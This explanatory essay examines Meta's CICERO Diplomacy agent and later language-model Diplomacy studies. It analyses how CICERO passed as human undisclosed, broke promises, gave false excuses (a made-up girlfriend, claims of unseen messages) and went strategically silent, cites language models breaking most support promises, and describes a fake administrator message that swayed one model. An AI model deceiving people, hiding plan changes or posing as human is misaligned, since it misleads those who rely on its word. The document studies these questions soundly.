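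The study attributes CICERO's victories to its strategy rather than its communication. CICERO was very strong tactically and less persuasive than people, but this doesn't show that communication contributed little to its victories. A player can be less persuasive than others and still gain a lot from being able to talk.

Neither Meta nor the outside researchers ran the obvious test, which would be to have a silent CICERO play against people who can talk and compare its score with the normal version's. The outside researchers planned 5 to 10 further games in which CICERO could message people only about game actions.

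Without such a test, the counts of coordinated supports in the league are the best available evidence, and they suggest a real but modest benefit within each turn. They don't capture the attacks that CICERO avoided by staying on good terms with its neighbors, and avoiding those attacks may have helped it more.

### Language models without a planner

CICERO combined a small language model with a planner because the language models of the time could not play well on their own. Much larger general-purpose models can now play from written instructions. The four studies below tested such models, but not against CICERO or people, so they cannot show whether these models are stronger than CICERO.

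*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness, a program that describes the board to a language model in words, delivers its messages and submits its orders. The description includes each unit's nearest enemies and the shortest paths to centers the player does not control. The model also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other power, from enemy to ally. The model needs no training on Diplomacy.

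In the main test, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games lasted up to 25 game years, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. A model's score combined the years it survived, its final number of centers and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The weakest model, Gemma 3 12B, scored 29.4. The leaders' margins of error were about three points, so their order is uncertain. Larger models generally did better.

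The models still made elementary mistakes. The game software rejected 6% to 14% of their orders, even though the prompt listed every legal move. CICERO's planner prevents most such mistakes.

The models were also passive. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, making them more aggressive each time. The final version claimed that holding leads to a 0% win rate. The rewrites reduced the share of hold orders to 24.1%. With the final instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France against weak opponents, up from three.

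In silent games, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, which is unlikely to be chance. When the models could talk, its lead was only 0.65 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. However, they did not test whether the lead differed between the two formats, and with 20 games per model the change may be noise.

### Promises and persuasion among language models

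The models often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o find promises in the messages and another check them against the next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The four models tested broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

These higher rates are not directly comparable with CICERO's 0.8%, because they are shares of promises, while CICERO's is a share of all messages, most of which contain no commitment. A broken promise of support may also be a mistake rather than a betrayal, since support orders were the hardest for models to write correctly.

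In another experiment, Turkey had to improve its standing with six powers that all regarded it as an enemy. Mistral-Small played all six, and several stronger models took turns as Turkey. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message posing as an administrator's command to obey succeeded 31% of the time. Like CICERO's imitation agents, Mistral-Small was easy to influence with messages that would not fool most people. But the test measured only the relationships Mistral-Small declared, not whether it ordered its units differently afterwards.

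*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. All eight correlated positively with gaining centers in the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. CICERO's intents are designed for discussing moves and cannot express rapport.

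The correlations are weak, and they don't show that the tactics caused the gains. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and a player who is doing well may attract more conversation. The same problem made message counts misleading in Meta's simulations. However, Li and colleagues found that eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centers at the time, so a strong position doesn't fully explain the correlations.

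Three language models with 8 to 24 billion parameters then wrote replies in 1,000 situations from human games. The models used a different mix of tactics from people and had particular trouble with reassurance and personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought them somewhat closer to the human mix. Nobody played these situations out, so the experiment does not show whether the more humanlike replies would have won more centers.

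### Results from 2026

Other researchers have started to train large models on Diplomacy itself. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in the same harness to train Qwen3-235B, an open model. The model earned 1 point for each center it gained and 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement turns, so 50 messages were worth as much as a center. Its play improved in one training run but not in another.

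Unlike CICERO's self-play, this training had no penalty for drifting from the original model. Early and late training differed in habits such as adopting the persona of Napoleon or another emperor and switching languages mid-conversation. Both habits would probably look odd to human opponents. Yan and colleagues also used what they learned to write better instructions for an untrained model, which raised its score by 14.2%.

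A newer model was still cautious without special instructions. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chan (2026) had seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. The study was mainly about how divination texts in one player's prompt affected the game. In the 11 games without such texts, that player ordered its units to hold 44.3% of the time and to support another player only 3.9% of the time. It had the smallest and weakest state on the map, so some of this caution may have been sensible.

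## How CICERO passed as human, and what timing had to do with it

Nobody told CICERO's 82 league opponents that they were playing against a machine, and none seems to have worked it out during a game. This matters for the results because people may play differently if they know their opponent is a machine. The team had worried that an unnatural rhythm of messages could expose the agent, but there is little evidence that its timing either exposed it or helped it pass as human.

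### Why recognition would have hurt

Some Diplomacy players will attack an agent simply because it is a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues report that after Meta's earlier trials of no-press Diplomacy, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. They often failed because they could see only its moves. In full Diplomacy they could also have used its messages to identify it, and an agent that several neighbors attack for being a machine has little chance, however well it plays.

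An opponent who knows the agent's habits can also exploit them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that CICERO benefited from other players' fear of retaliation, though it seldom retaliated. A person who has been betrayed may spend the rest of the game on revenge, so neighbors hesitate to betray anyone. CICERO mostly does whatever is best for its own score from the current position, but opponents who think it is a person still hesitate to betray it.

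Suppose Italy could gain three points by taking Trieste from Austria, but would lose 12 if Austria took revenge. (These numbers are invented.) If Italy thinks the chance of revenge is 30%, attacking would lose it 0.6 points on average. If Italy knows that Austria is CICERO and lowers its estimate to 5%, attacking would gain it 2.4 points on average.

Noam Brown confirmed in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the team had designed CICERO for games in which all players are anonymous and come from a large pool. Players in these games don't know which opponent is a machine, or whether any of them is. They can reasonably assume that any opponent might retaliate, so CICERO benefits from a reputation for retaliation without having to build one.

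The planner assumes that opponents are unsure of CICERO's anchor strength because they don't know which player is the machine. According to Brown, if everyone knew this from the start, the planner should assume that they also know the low value CICERO uses. CICERO would then vary its moves much more, which would make it harder to exploit.

Brown was responding to a video of a game in which one strong player, as Russia, knowingly faced six copies of CICERO. By Mowshowitz's account, the player got into trouble early by treating Austria as a person. Austria had not answered him that turn, so he feared an attack and broke an agreement to keep out of Galicia, which led to a nearly fatal war. From spring 1904 he asked himself what a bot would do, and he took advantage of the copies' reluctance to retaliate. His position recovered, though Mowshowitz also credits a well-timed Italian attack on Austria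 and a lucky guess. Brown objected that the team had never meant CICERO to be judged in this setting. That is fair, and a single game proves little, but this one illustrates how a player can take advantage of knowing that his opponents are bots.

A participant in the forum thread *Facebook AI attains human-level in Diplomacy* thought that repeated deception would be an even bigger problem if players knew CICERO was a bot. An opponent might promise to support its attack on Munich, break the promise, and then make it three more times. CICERO's short memory makes this plausible, although it is less likely to predict that a player will keep a promise if that player has recently broken others. Another participant pointed out that human players also threaten revenge more often than they take it, so CICERO differs from them only in degree.

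### Hiding from people and resisting lies

Message timing can help CICERO avoid detection, but not resist lies. If Italy falsely promises support, CICERO's planner protects it by estimating what Italy would gain by breaking the promise. Waiting 15 seconds or a minute to answer doesn't change that estimate unless new messages arrive in the meantime.

In the 2024 games, people who knew that a machine was playing lied to CICERO more often than to each other. An agent that passes as human may therefore be told fewer lies, but it is no better at detecting them.

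### Suspicion in the league

Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during the 40 games indicated that a player believed an opponent was an AI. After one game, a player said in the chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead the other players to discover the agent.

The players had several chances to notice that CICERO was not human. Of the 82 people, 45 met it in more than one game, and two met it 11 times. CICERO also stayed out of the conversations that players hold after a game. A team member answering for MetaAI_Official said they had discussed this several times, but every solution felt like faking it, including having a person write the messages. It is a little odd for a player to chat during games and never afterwards, though many people presumably log off when a game ends.

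Some players may have suspected that an opponent was a machine without saying so. A player who suspects France of being a machine gains little by telling France, and may prefer to use the knowledge. Others may have wondered briefly and gone back to their moves. A better test would have asked every player, after each game, to rate how likely each opponent was to be a machine.

Sources disagree on whether Meta asked players after the games if any opponent was a computer. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* mentions in passing that it did, but the *Science* paper gives no results from such a question. The *Science* paper bases its account of CICERO passing as human on the absence of accusations. It describes telling players about the agent after the games, but not surveying them.

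In the 2024 games, the researchers did ask players about their suspicions, and the study concludes that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know that such agents may be present. The study's identification scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, as explained earlier, but many players clearly had suspicions when asked. The quiet in the league is therefore weak evidence that players there believed CICERO was human.

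The two sets of games differed in other ways besides the warning. The 2024 games had negotiation turns of ten minutes instead of five, several copies of CICERO at each table, and players recruited from Diplomacy forums after CICERO had become well known. Any of these differences could have made CICERO easier to recognize.

### Why it went unnoticed

The simplest explanation for why CICERO passed as human is that the league's players had no particular reason to look for a machine. In 2022, few people would have expected a program to negotiate in fluent English over a two-hour game. When an opponent wrote something strange, it was more natural to assume that a person was tired or careless than that the opponent was an AI.

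Players could not see usernames during a game, which made it hard to gather evidence that an opponent was a bot. Someone who noticed an odd habit in one game could not easily check whether the same opponent had it in the next. CICERO also used more than one account.

Each opponent had little text to judge. CICERO sent 5,277 messages over 40 games with six opponents each, or about 22 messages per opponent per game and between one and two per turn. In the team's development games, about 6% of the messages that passed the nonsense classifiers were still nonsense. If the rate was the same in the league, a typical opponent received about one nonsensical message per game.

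Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such mistakes did not arouse suspicion because players were short of time and people occasionally make similar ones. Both reasons are plausible. A player with five minutes for six conversations has an average of 50 seconds for each, including time to study the board. People in that position confuse Tyrolia with Trieste, forget what they proposed two minutes ago and answer the wrong question. CICERO had also learned to write from such people, including their abbreviations and their excuses for not replying.

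The team expected slower games to be harder for CICERO. Emily Dinan, answering for MetaAI_Official, said that people usually write longer and probably more complex messages in games with 24-hour turns, and have more time to question the bot about its mistakes, which could lead it to make more. Mowshowitz also thinks the short turns favored CICERO, since five minutes is very little time for a person to think, plan and talk. But this is partly an advantage in play rather than in passing as human, because an agent can benefit from its opponents' haste even if they all know it is a bot.

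The number of messages CICERO sent could have worked for or against it. Mowshowitz notes that people have limited attention and tend to write at length to those they want as allies and curtly to those they are about to attack. CICERO can write detailed messages to all six opponents on every turn, and each of them may take this as a sign of friendship. No player could see all six conversations, which might well have looked suspicious together.

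In the league, CICERO sent an ordinary number of messages in any single conversation. It received about 160 messages per game, or about 27 from each opponent, and sent each of them about 22. But in the 2024 games, CICERO sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as people did, which may have helped players there pick it out.

### What rhythm could have contributed

The team had replaced the scheduler's predicted waiting times with the fixed delay, so CICERO's message timing in the league was not copied from people. If the delays helped CICERO pass as a person, it was because people found them plausible.

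CICERO's reply times were probably plausible for a human. It never answered instantly, and an instant reply longer than "ok" would have been an obvious giveaway. Its computing time varied, so its delays varied too. A player who spends half a minute writing to Germany before checking for a reply from CICERO can't tell whether the reply took 15 seconds or 30.

Long messages were the most likely to look suspicious, because few people could have typed them so quickly, but a player would have noticed only if they were watching the conversation.

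Whether CICERO sent a message may have mattered more than how long it waited to send it. An agent that answered every message, including insults and bare acknowledgments, would have seemed strange at any speed. The scheduler let CICERO leave some messages unanswered, as people do.

CICERO's silences could have looked human even when they had a technical cause. Mowshowitz lists among its advantages that it did not give away an attack by going quiet, and he took Austria's silence in the demonstration game for a bug. But Markus Zijlstra recalled CICERO going silent before moves an ally would dislike, which suggests that it sometimes did give away an attack this way. In those cases, an opponent who had learned to read silence as a warning of an attack would have been right about CICERO, just as they would about a person.

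League players' remarks do not settle whether timing helped CICERO pass as human. One player, who had finished ahead of CICERO twice and behind it once, joined a Reddit exchange that began when edwardzachary785 asked how Meta had found its opponents. The player described a wide range of skill among the participants but did not mention how fast CICERO replied or whether its pace seemed odd.

No experiment isolated the effect of timing on suspicion. Meta's simulated games compared the fixed delay with predicted waiting times, but the opponents were programs and the measured outcome was the score. To measure the effect on people, researchers would need to assign different delays at random, keep the content and number of messages as similar as possible, and ask the players afterwards which opponents they thought were machines.

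### Reply delays in other experiments

Delays can affect how human a chatbot seems. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Is Not Always Better*, had 79 people use a customer-service chatbot online. One version replied almost instantly. The other delayed each reply according to the complexity of that reply and of the user's last message. People rated the delayed version as more humanlike, felt more strongly that they were dealing with a social partner, and were more satisfied with the conversation.

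*Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022), a later laboratory experiment with 202 people, found that a delay made the chatbot seem more of a social presence to people who had never used one before, but less of one to experienced users. People who have come to expect instant replies from software may see a pause as a fault.

These results support CICERO's minimum delay only indirectly. Participants rated how human a customer-service chatbot seemed, which is a different task from deciding whether an unseen opponent is a person. The experiments also compared a delay with almost no delay, so they don't show whether it matters if a reply takes 15 seconds or 40. They do suggest that a delay that grows with the complexity of the message would be worth trying, whereas CICERO's delay grew only with computing time.

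Turing tests measure more directly whether a machine can pass as human, because participants are trying to identify it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each participant exchange messages with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions included a detailed persona, and 36% of the time when they did not. In earlier tests with GPT-4, Jones and Bergen delayed the model's replies according to message length so that its speed would not reveal that it was a machine.

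The researchers controlled for delay but did not compare different delays, so their results cannot show how much it helped. The persona's effect does show that changing what a model writes, and in what style, can double how often it passes as human. If the same holds in Diplomacy, CICERO's training on millions of messages from players probably did more to disguise it than its 15-second delay. CICERO's opponents were also easier to fool than Jones and Bergen's participants, who knew that one of their two partners was a machine.

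### Testing people without telling them

Bakhtin and colleagues said they did not tell players which games included CICERO because they wanted to find out how well it could pass as human and expected disclosure to make its play harder to evaluate fairly. People talk to machines differently, and players might have tried to identify the agent and then favored or avoided it.

The second reason for concealment is stronger. The earlier no-press trials had shown that some players would hunt for an agent, and the extra lies people told CICERO in the 2024 games suggest that the concern was justified for full Diplomacy too. The first reason would be stronger if the team had carefully measured whether CICERO passed as human. Without published ratings from the players, the only evidence from the test is a lack of complaints.

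WebDiplomacy told its users in a general notice that it takes part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. The blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), which calls the project "fabulous work", points out that the site's terms warned players they might face AI agents. But a notice that mentions certain modes could lead someone in an ordinary league game to assume that all their opponents were people.

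After the experiments, Meta told all participants that they had played with an AI agent. It asked for their consent to publish their conversations with CICERO and offered them ways to contact the researchers. Because they were told afterward, players could choose whether their conversations were published but not whether to take part. The 40 games took 72 hours, so with six opponents in each, people spent up to a combined 432 hours in an experiment without knowing it, and some lost a tournament to a competitor they had not agreed to face.

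The harm to any one player was probably small, since players got the game they had signed up for, Diplomacy against strangers who might deceive them. A team member said the feedback he personally received described the league as a really fun event, though people who were annoyed may have been less likely to tell him.

Meta could have announced that some league games would include a machine without saying which. Players could then have declined to take part, but those who played would have tried harder to spot the machine. Diplodocus did very well in its no-press tournament although some players were looking for it, but an agent that also writes messages is easier to find. Players in the 2024 study got a more specific warning. They were told beforehand that they would face a machine, and had to guess which opponents were machines. Even a more general warning would probably have changed what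 the league tested, though it would also have made the test more ethical.

Some critics objected to the project as a whole. Mowshowitz thought it should lower people's opinion of Meta, and a participant in the forum thread would have advised against training an AI to deceive and manipulate people. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that similar methods could be used to manipulate people, for example to defraud them. They pointed to two possible safeguards: research on distinguishing human from machine text, and rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings.

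Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is does not break the law. The law would not have applied to CICERO, which was used for research in a board game league and for neither of these purposes. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled, but it exempts video game bots that can talk only about the game.

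The European Union's rule is broader because it applies whatever the purpose of the conversation. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A gaming site that offered CICERO to European players as a hidden opponent would probably break this rule. However, the Act does not cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so repeating Meta's experiment without telling the players might still be legal.

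## Whether CICERO was honest

Meta presented CICERO as an honest player of a game in which lying is common. In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". A year later, other researchers read the game transcripts and called CICERO an expert liar. Nobody disputes that CICERO broke promises, but researchers disagree about why it broke them and whether that amounts to deception.

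### What Meta claimed

Mike Lewis, a co-author of the paper, tweeted that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind…", according to the news article *It never “intentionally” lies*. On Reddit, team members posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO may not follow through on what it has discussed, because its plans can change, but that it "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents. They added that the best human players rarely lie, because a lie destroys the trust they have built.

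These statements mean only that CICERO is sincere when it writes a message, so it can still break an agreement later. Press coverage often missed this distinction. Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie* described the agent as totally honest, and The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said that it does not renege on deals. Meta did little to discourage this impression. On a Meta AI promotional page, two players discuss CICERO's strength "through its use of honesty".

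### Why a promise usually matches the plan

CICERO's design supports Meta's claim. The agent bases both its messages and its orders on the same planned action, so the two agree as long as the plan doesn't change. Brown and colleagues explain that the planner produces a single action rather than a range of options to keep CICERO's behavior consistent with its messages. The truthful training data, the filter against contradictions and the planner's small preference for actions that fit the conversation also promote this consistency.

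Some messages still contradicted the plan when CICERO sent them. In testing, the filter against contradictions let seven such messages through. If the same rate held in the league, about 0.9% of the messages that passed this filter would have contradicted the plan, or roughly one per game. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it is based on so few messages and they came from an early version of the agent.

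CICERO's plans also cover only part of what it wrote about. Intents contain only orders, up to the next movement turn. If CICERO promises Italy a lasting alliance, it has no plan for later years that could make the promise sincere or insincere.

### A sincere promise broken within five minutes

CICERO recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it submits the latest plan when the turn ends. CICERO can therefore make a promise that matches its current plan but becomes false a few minutes later.

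In this invented turn, CICERO plays Austria and has an army in Serbia. Turkey has armies in Bulgaria and Rumania. Italy wants to attack Bulgaria from Greece. The two middle columns show Austria's expected score.

| Time | Event | If Serbia supports Italy | If Serbia attacks Rumania | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | Italy asks for support into Bulgaria | 18.0% | 16.5% | Support Italy |
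| 1:00 | CICERO promises Italy the support | 18.0% | 16.5% | Support Italy |
| 3:00 | Russia offers to support an Austrian attack on Rumania | 18.0% | 20.0% | Attack Rumania |
| 3:30 | CICERO accepts Russia's offer | 18.0% | 20.0% | Attack Rumania |
| 5:00 | The turn ends | | | CICERO orders the attack on Rumania |

The promise to Italy does affect CICERO's calculation at 3:00. If the anchor policy gives keeping it a probability of 0.60 and attacking Rumania 0.15, keeping the promise gets an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.60/0.15), or about 0.4 percentage points. The attack gains two percentage points, so CICERO changes its plan.

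CICERO's message matched its plan at 1:00 but was false by 3:00, and Austria now benefits from Italy's belief in it. If Italy attacks Bulgaria, the Turkish army there can't support the one in Rumania, so Austria's own attack is more likely to succeed, even though Italy's attack fails for lack of support.

CICERO has two minutes to warn Italy. But the value filter may drop the warning, because Italy might respond by calling off its attack, which would lower Austria's expected score.

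Brown and colleagues defend this kind of discretion by comparing it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce that they are about to play rock. The comparison is a fair defense of hiding an attack from an enemy. It is less convincing here because Italy is relying on something CICERO told it, while a rock-paper-scissors player who stays silent has not created a false belief that needs correcting.

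### The case against Meta's claims

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues made the best-known case that CICERO was dishonest. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require a system to have beliefs or goals, only to show patterns of behavior that people would call deceptive in a human. The journal *Patterns* published a later version, *AI deception* (2024), with the same definition.

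Park and colleagues set two conditions for promises. A commitment must be honest when the speaker makes it, and the speaker must then keep it. They report selected cases from the game transcripts in which they argue CICERO failed each condition, but do not estimate how often such cases occurred.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. It finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that it wasn't a change of mind, because CICERO made its plan with Germany before its promise to England.

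The other three examples are simpler:

- As France, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria.
- After an outage of ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

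### Testing the North Sea example

A single change of plan can't explain the order of the messages, but CICERO can change its plan many times in one turn. It could have planned the attack with Germany, switched to supporting England after a message from England, made a sincere promise, and then switched back after hearing from Germany again. The forum post *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception.

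Neither Park and colleagues nor the post considers another possible explanation. In the league, each conversation ran on its own machine, so the machine writing to England may have planned to support England while the machine writing to Germany planned the attack. CICERO could then have made both statements without changing its plan.

The promise may also have been one of the messages that contradicted the plan but that the filters failed to block. It was conditional, and an intent contains orders but no conditions. The dialogue model could easily have added an offer to help "if anyone invaded" because human players often make such offers.

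The most incriminating detail is CICERO's remark to Germany near the end. According to the post, CICERO wrote that England thought France was supporting him. CICERO could have written this without any plan to create or exploit England's mistake, although the message sounds like a plotter checking that the trick has worked. The dialogue model receives all of CICERO's conversations, including the earlier promise to England, and it learned from people who wrote such remarks while plotting.

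The intents behind these messages would be much better evidence than the messages. The promise to England was false when CICERO sent it if the intent behind it already contained the attack, and sincere if that intent contained support for England. Park and colleagues argue from the wording and order of the messages, which fit either possibility, so their claim that replanning cannot explain the example is too strong.

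A scheme planned in advance seems the least likely explanation. CICERO would have to plan a sequence of messages to build a false alliance and exploit it later, but its planner chooses only orders for the current turn. England was still misled, and CICERO apparently did not warn it.

Later accounts strengthened the accusation without adding evidence. In *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, the critics wrote that CICERO had approached Germany with a plan to trick England. According to the forum post, CICERO's first message only asked which of them should move to the North Sea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, repeats the charge of premeditated deception as fact.

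### Testing the other examples

Replanning easily explains the broken agreement about the demilitarized zone. CICERO agreed to it when peace with England looked best and proposed an attack when attacking looked better. The planner had never considered whether to keep any part of the agreement that covered later turns. A few chosen cases can't establish Park and colleagues' claim that CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies". In the 2024 games, people broke commitments to each other about twice as often as CICERO broke commitments to them.

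The attack on Russia has the same explanation, but CICERO's answer to Russia raises a separate problem because the dialogue model had no access to the reasons for the attack. It received the orders but not the planner's predictions or expected scores. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, in which case the answer was right by luck. More likely, the model imitated what a human player would typically write after betraying someone, including the words "to be honest".

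The story about the girlfriend is the clearest falsehood and the easiest to explain without planning. The model's input included the time since the last message, and people who have been away from a game often give personal reasons. The dialogue model was known to invent such details.

Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped CICERO by making the other player trust it as a human. In an appendix, they also say that CICERO's goal in making the excuse was to win by building trust. The first claim is plausible, but the design gives little support to the second, because the planner could not specify an excuse and the dialogue model was trained to predict human messages, not to win. Any intention to make players believe that CICERO was human belonged to the researchers, who entered it in the league without telling them it was an AI.

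### Meta's reply and the problem of warning

When Park and colleagues' article drew wide press coverage in 2024, Meta told the New York Post that its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", a statement reproduced in Prophecy Update's blog post *AI systems are learning to lie* (2024). Meta did not dispute any of the article's examples there, but addressed whether a game-playing agent's behavior should worry anyone outside the game. The post concludes that an agent trained only on Diplomacy's rules was essentially trained to lie, but CICERO learned from human games, and Meta had tried to keep lies out of the labels that connected plans to messages.

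On the facts, Meta still argues, as it did in 2022, that CICERO changes its plans. Even if every promise was sincere, this defense would fail under Park and colleagues' second condition, which requires the speaker to keep the commitment.

That condition is too strict, as *We need to talk about Cicero* argues with an example about two people who agree to share a flat. If one of them is then offered a dream job in another town, backing out need not be dishonest, but it matters whether they tell the other person right away or say nothing for weeks. Someone who had secretly signed for another flat before making the agreement was dishonest from the start.

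Meta's position is weakest where CICERO changed plans without telling the other player. A player who changes plans and says so has been honest, though perhaps unreliable, but according to the post, CICERO never gave such warnings. The post gives no count to support this, but CICERO's design makes warnings unlikely. Nothing in it checks whether a new plan breaks an earlier promise, so it has no particular reason to write to Italy when its plan changes.

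The post also argues that some deception must have helped CICERO win, since it won so often in a game that rewards deception. This argument is circular because it assumes that CICERO's habits were close to the best possible. Nobody has compared CICERO with a version that keeps every promise or warns its allies. MetaAI_Official and Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert on the team, both thought that the trust lost through frequent lying would outweigh any gains.

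### Silence and false excuses

Zijlstra's recollections in Dharna and colleagues support both sides. He says CICERO generally would not lie about what it was doing. The messages its filters rejected before it went silent on a player were honest about the move it was planning. It also sometimes went silent when an ally turned down its proposal and suggested something worse for CICERO.

Zijlstra attributes the silence to the filter that checks whether a message is strategically advantageous, which does not quite fit the published design. Brown and colleagues describe that filter as removing only the worst three of eight candidates, so it could not have silenced CICERO on its own. Other filters probably rejected the rest, or he may be remembering an earlier version. Either way, his account confirms that CICERO withheld honest messages when they would have hurt its position.

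CICERO's silence was a side effect of a filter that its developers built to stop it from giving away its plans. Dharna and colleagues present the silence as a case of an AI system learning to exploit the negotiation phase, but CICERO did not learn to withhold messages.

The apologies that followed are harder to defend. CICERO said it had not seen the ally's message in time, but it processes each incoming message and replans, so this was false whenever the message had arrived before the deadline. Even if CICERO had been slow to process the message, it had no grounds for saying it would have ordered something else.

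If CICERO picked up the excuse from people, as Zijlstra presumes, the excuse was no more calculated than the story about the girlfriend. But CICERO used the excuse repeatedly, and it caused a specific false belief and helped CICERO. That makes it a better example of deception in Park and colleagues' sense than some of the examples they chose.

### Whether deception requires an intention

On the traditional definition, a liar says something they believe is false and intends the listener to believe it. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues in *Would AI lie to you*, in Communications of the ACM, that AI systems have no intentions and so cannot lie in this sense. If he is right, Meta's statement that CICERO never intentionally backstabs is equally true of every other AI system.

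Park and colleagues reply that many philosophers are functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays rather than by what it is made of. Some functionalists would say that a system intends something if attributing that intention to it best explains its behavior. Others also require the system to have internal representations that have a meaning and cause the behavior.

CICERO is an unusually clear case for the stricter view. Its current plan is an explicit list of orders, which influences both its messages and its moves. It is reasonable to say that CICERO intends to move its army to Rumania, but an intention to deceive is much harder to find. That would require a representation of Italy holding a false belief and a process aimed at producing that belief.

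The value filter comes closest to selecting for deception. Brown and colleagues write that it chooses messages that influence the partner's policy to the agent's benefit. In the invented turn, it would favor messages that leave Italy expecting support. But the filter compares only Austria's expected scores and doesn't check whether Italy's beliefs are true, so it would treat an equally useful true belief the same way.

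*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes agents that target another player's reasoning from agents that learn to hide information without any explicit model of an opponent, and gives CICERO as an example of the second kind. This underestimates CICERO, whose planner and value filter both predict how a particular opponent will act.

A more dismissive view is that CICERO's messages are too disconnected from its actions for honesty to be an issue. Jonathan May, a co-author of *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, said that CICERO repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that its talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing", according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). His description fits the excuses well, but not the messages about current moves, most of which experts found consistent with CICERO's plan.

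If deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, CICERO's broken promises were mostly not deceptive, because they were sincere statements of plans that later changed. Its false excuses were imitations of human players' messages. On that definition, Meta's phrase "largely honest" fairly describes what CICERO wrote about its current moves, but it doesn't cover how long those plans would last.

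If producing false beliefs is enough for dishonesty, whether CICERO was honest depends on what makes those beliefs systematic. CICERO broke promises because its planner gave up an agreement whenever another action was sufficiently better, and its value filter made the other player less likely to find out in time. Park and colleagues can reasonably say that this pattern serves a goal other than truth. But their definition is then broad enough to cover a poker program that bluffs, which they include in their survey, and perhaps any negotiator who makes sincere promises and breaks some of them when circumstances change.

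### Detecting deceptive proposals

A player deciding whether to trust an offer mainly needs to know which promises are likely to be broken. If Austria breaks a promise to Italy, Italy loses the same battle whether Austria lied or changed its mind.

Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector, CTRL-D, that looks for deceptive proposals by estimating how much the sender would gain from deceiving the recipient and how much the recipient would lose by believing the sender. It uses CICERO's value function to make both estimates.

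In an invented example, Italy offers to support Austria's attack on Bohemia and suggests that Austria send its fleet from Trieste to Albania.

| What happens if Austria agrees | Austria's expected score | Italy's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Italy gives the support | 20% | 17% |
| Italy takes Trieste instead | 11% | 21% |

Italy would gain four points by breaking its word and Austria would lose nine, so Austria should be wary of this offer, however friendly it sounds. The same message would be much less suspicious if Italy had nothing to gain by taking Trieste.

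The comparison shows that Italy has a motive and an opportunity to betray Austria, but not that Italy is lying. Italy may be sincere and still have a profitable way to betray Austria, as neighbors in Diplomacy often do. The value function also has no access to the conversation, so it can't account for whether Italy has kept its word for six years or broken it twice. A detector trained on the wording of messages, like those based on *It Takes Two to Lie*, can use some of that information but estimates poorly what a betrayal would be worth.

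The lack of evidence about CICERO's intentions would matter less to an opponent. CICERO's promises about current moves usually match its plan at the time, so their wording gives little warning that it will break them. But an opponent can estimate whether CICERO will have a better move by the end of the turn.
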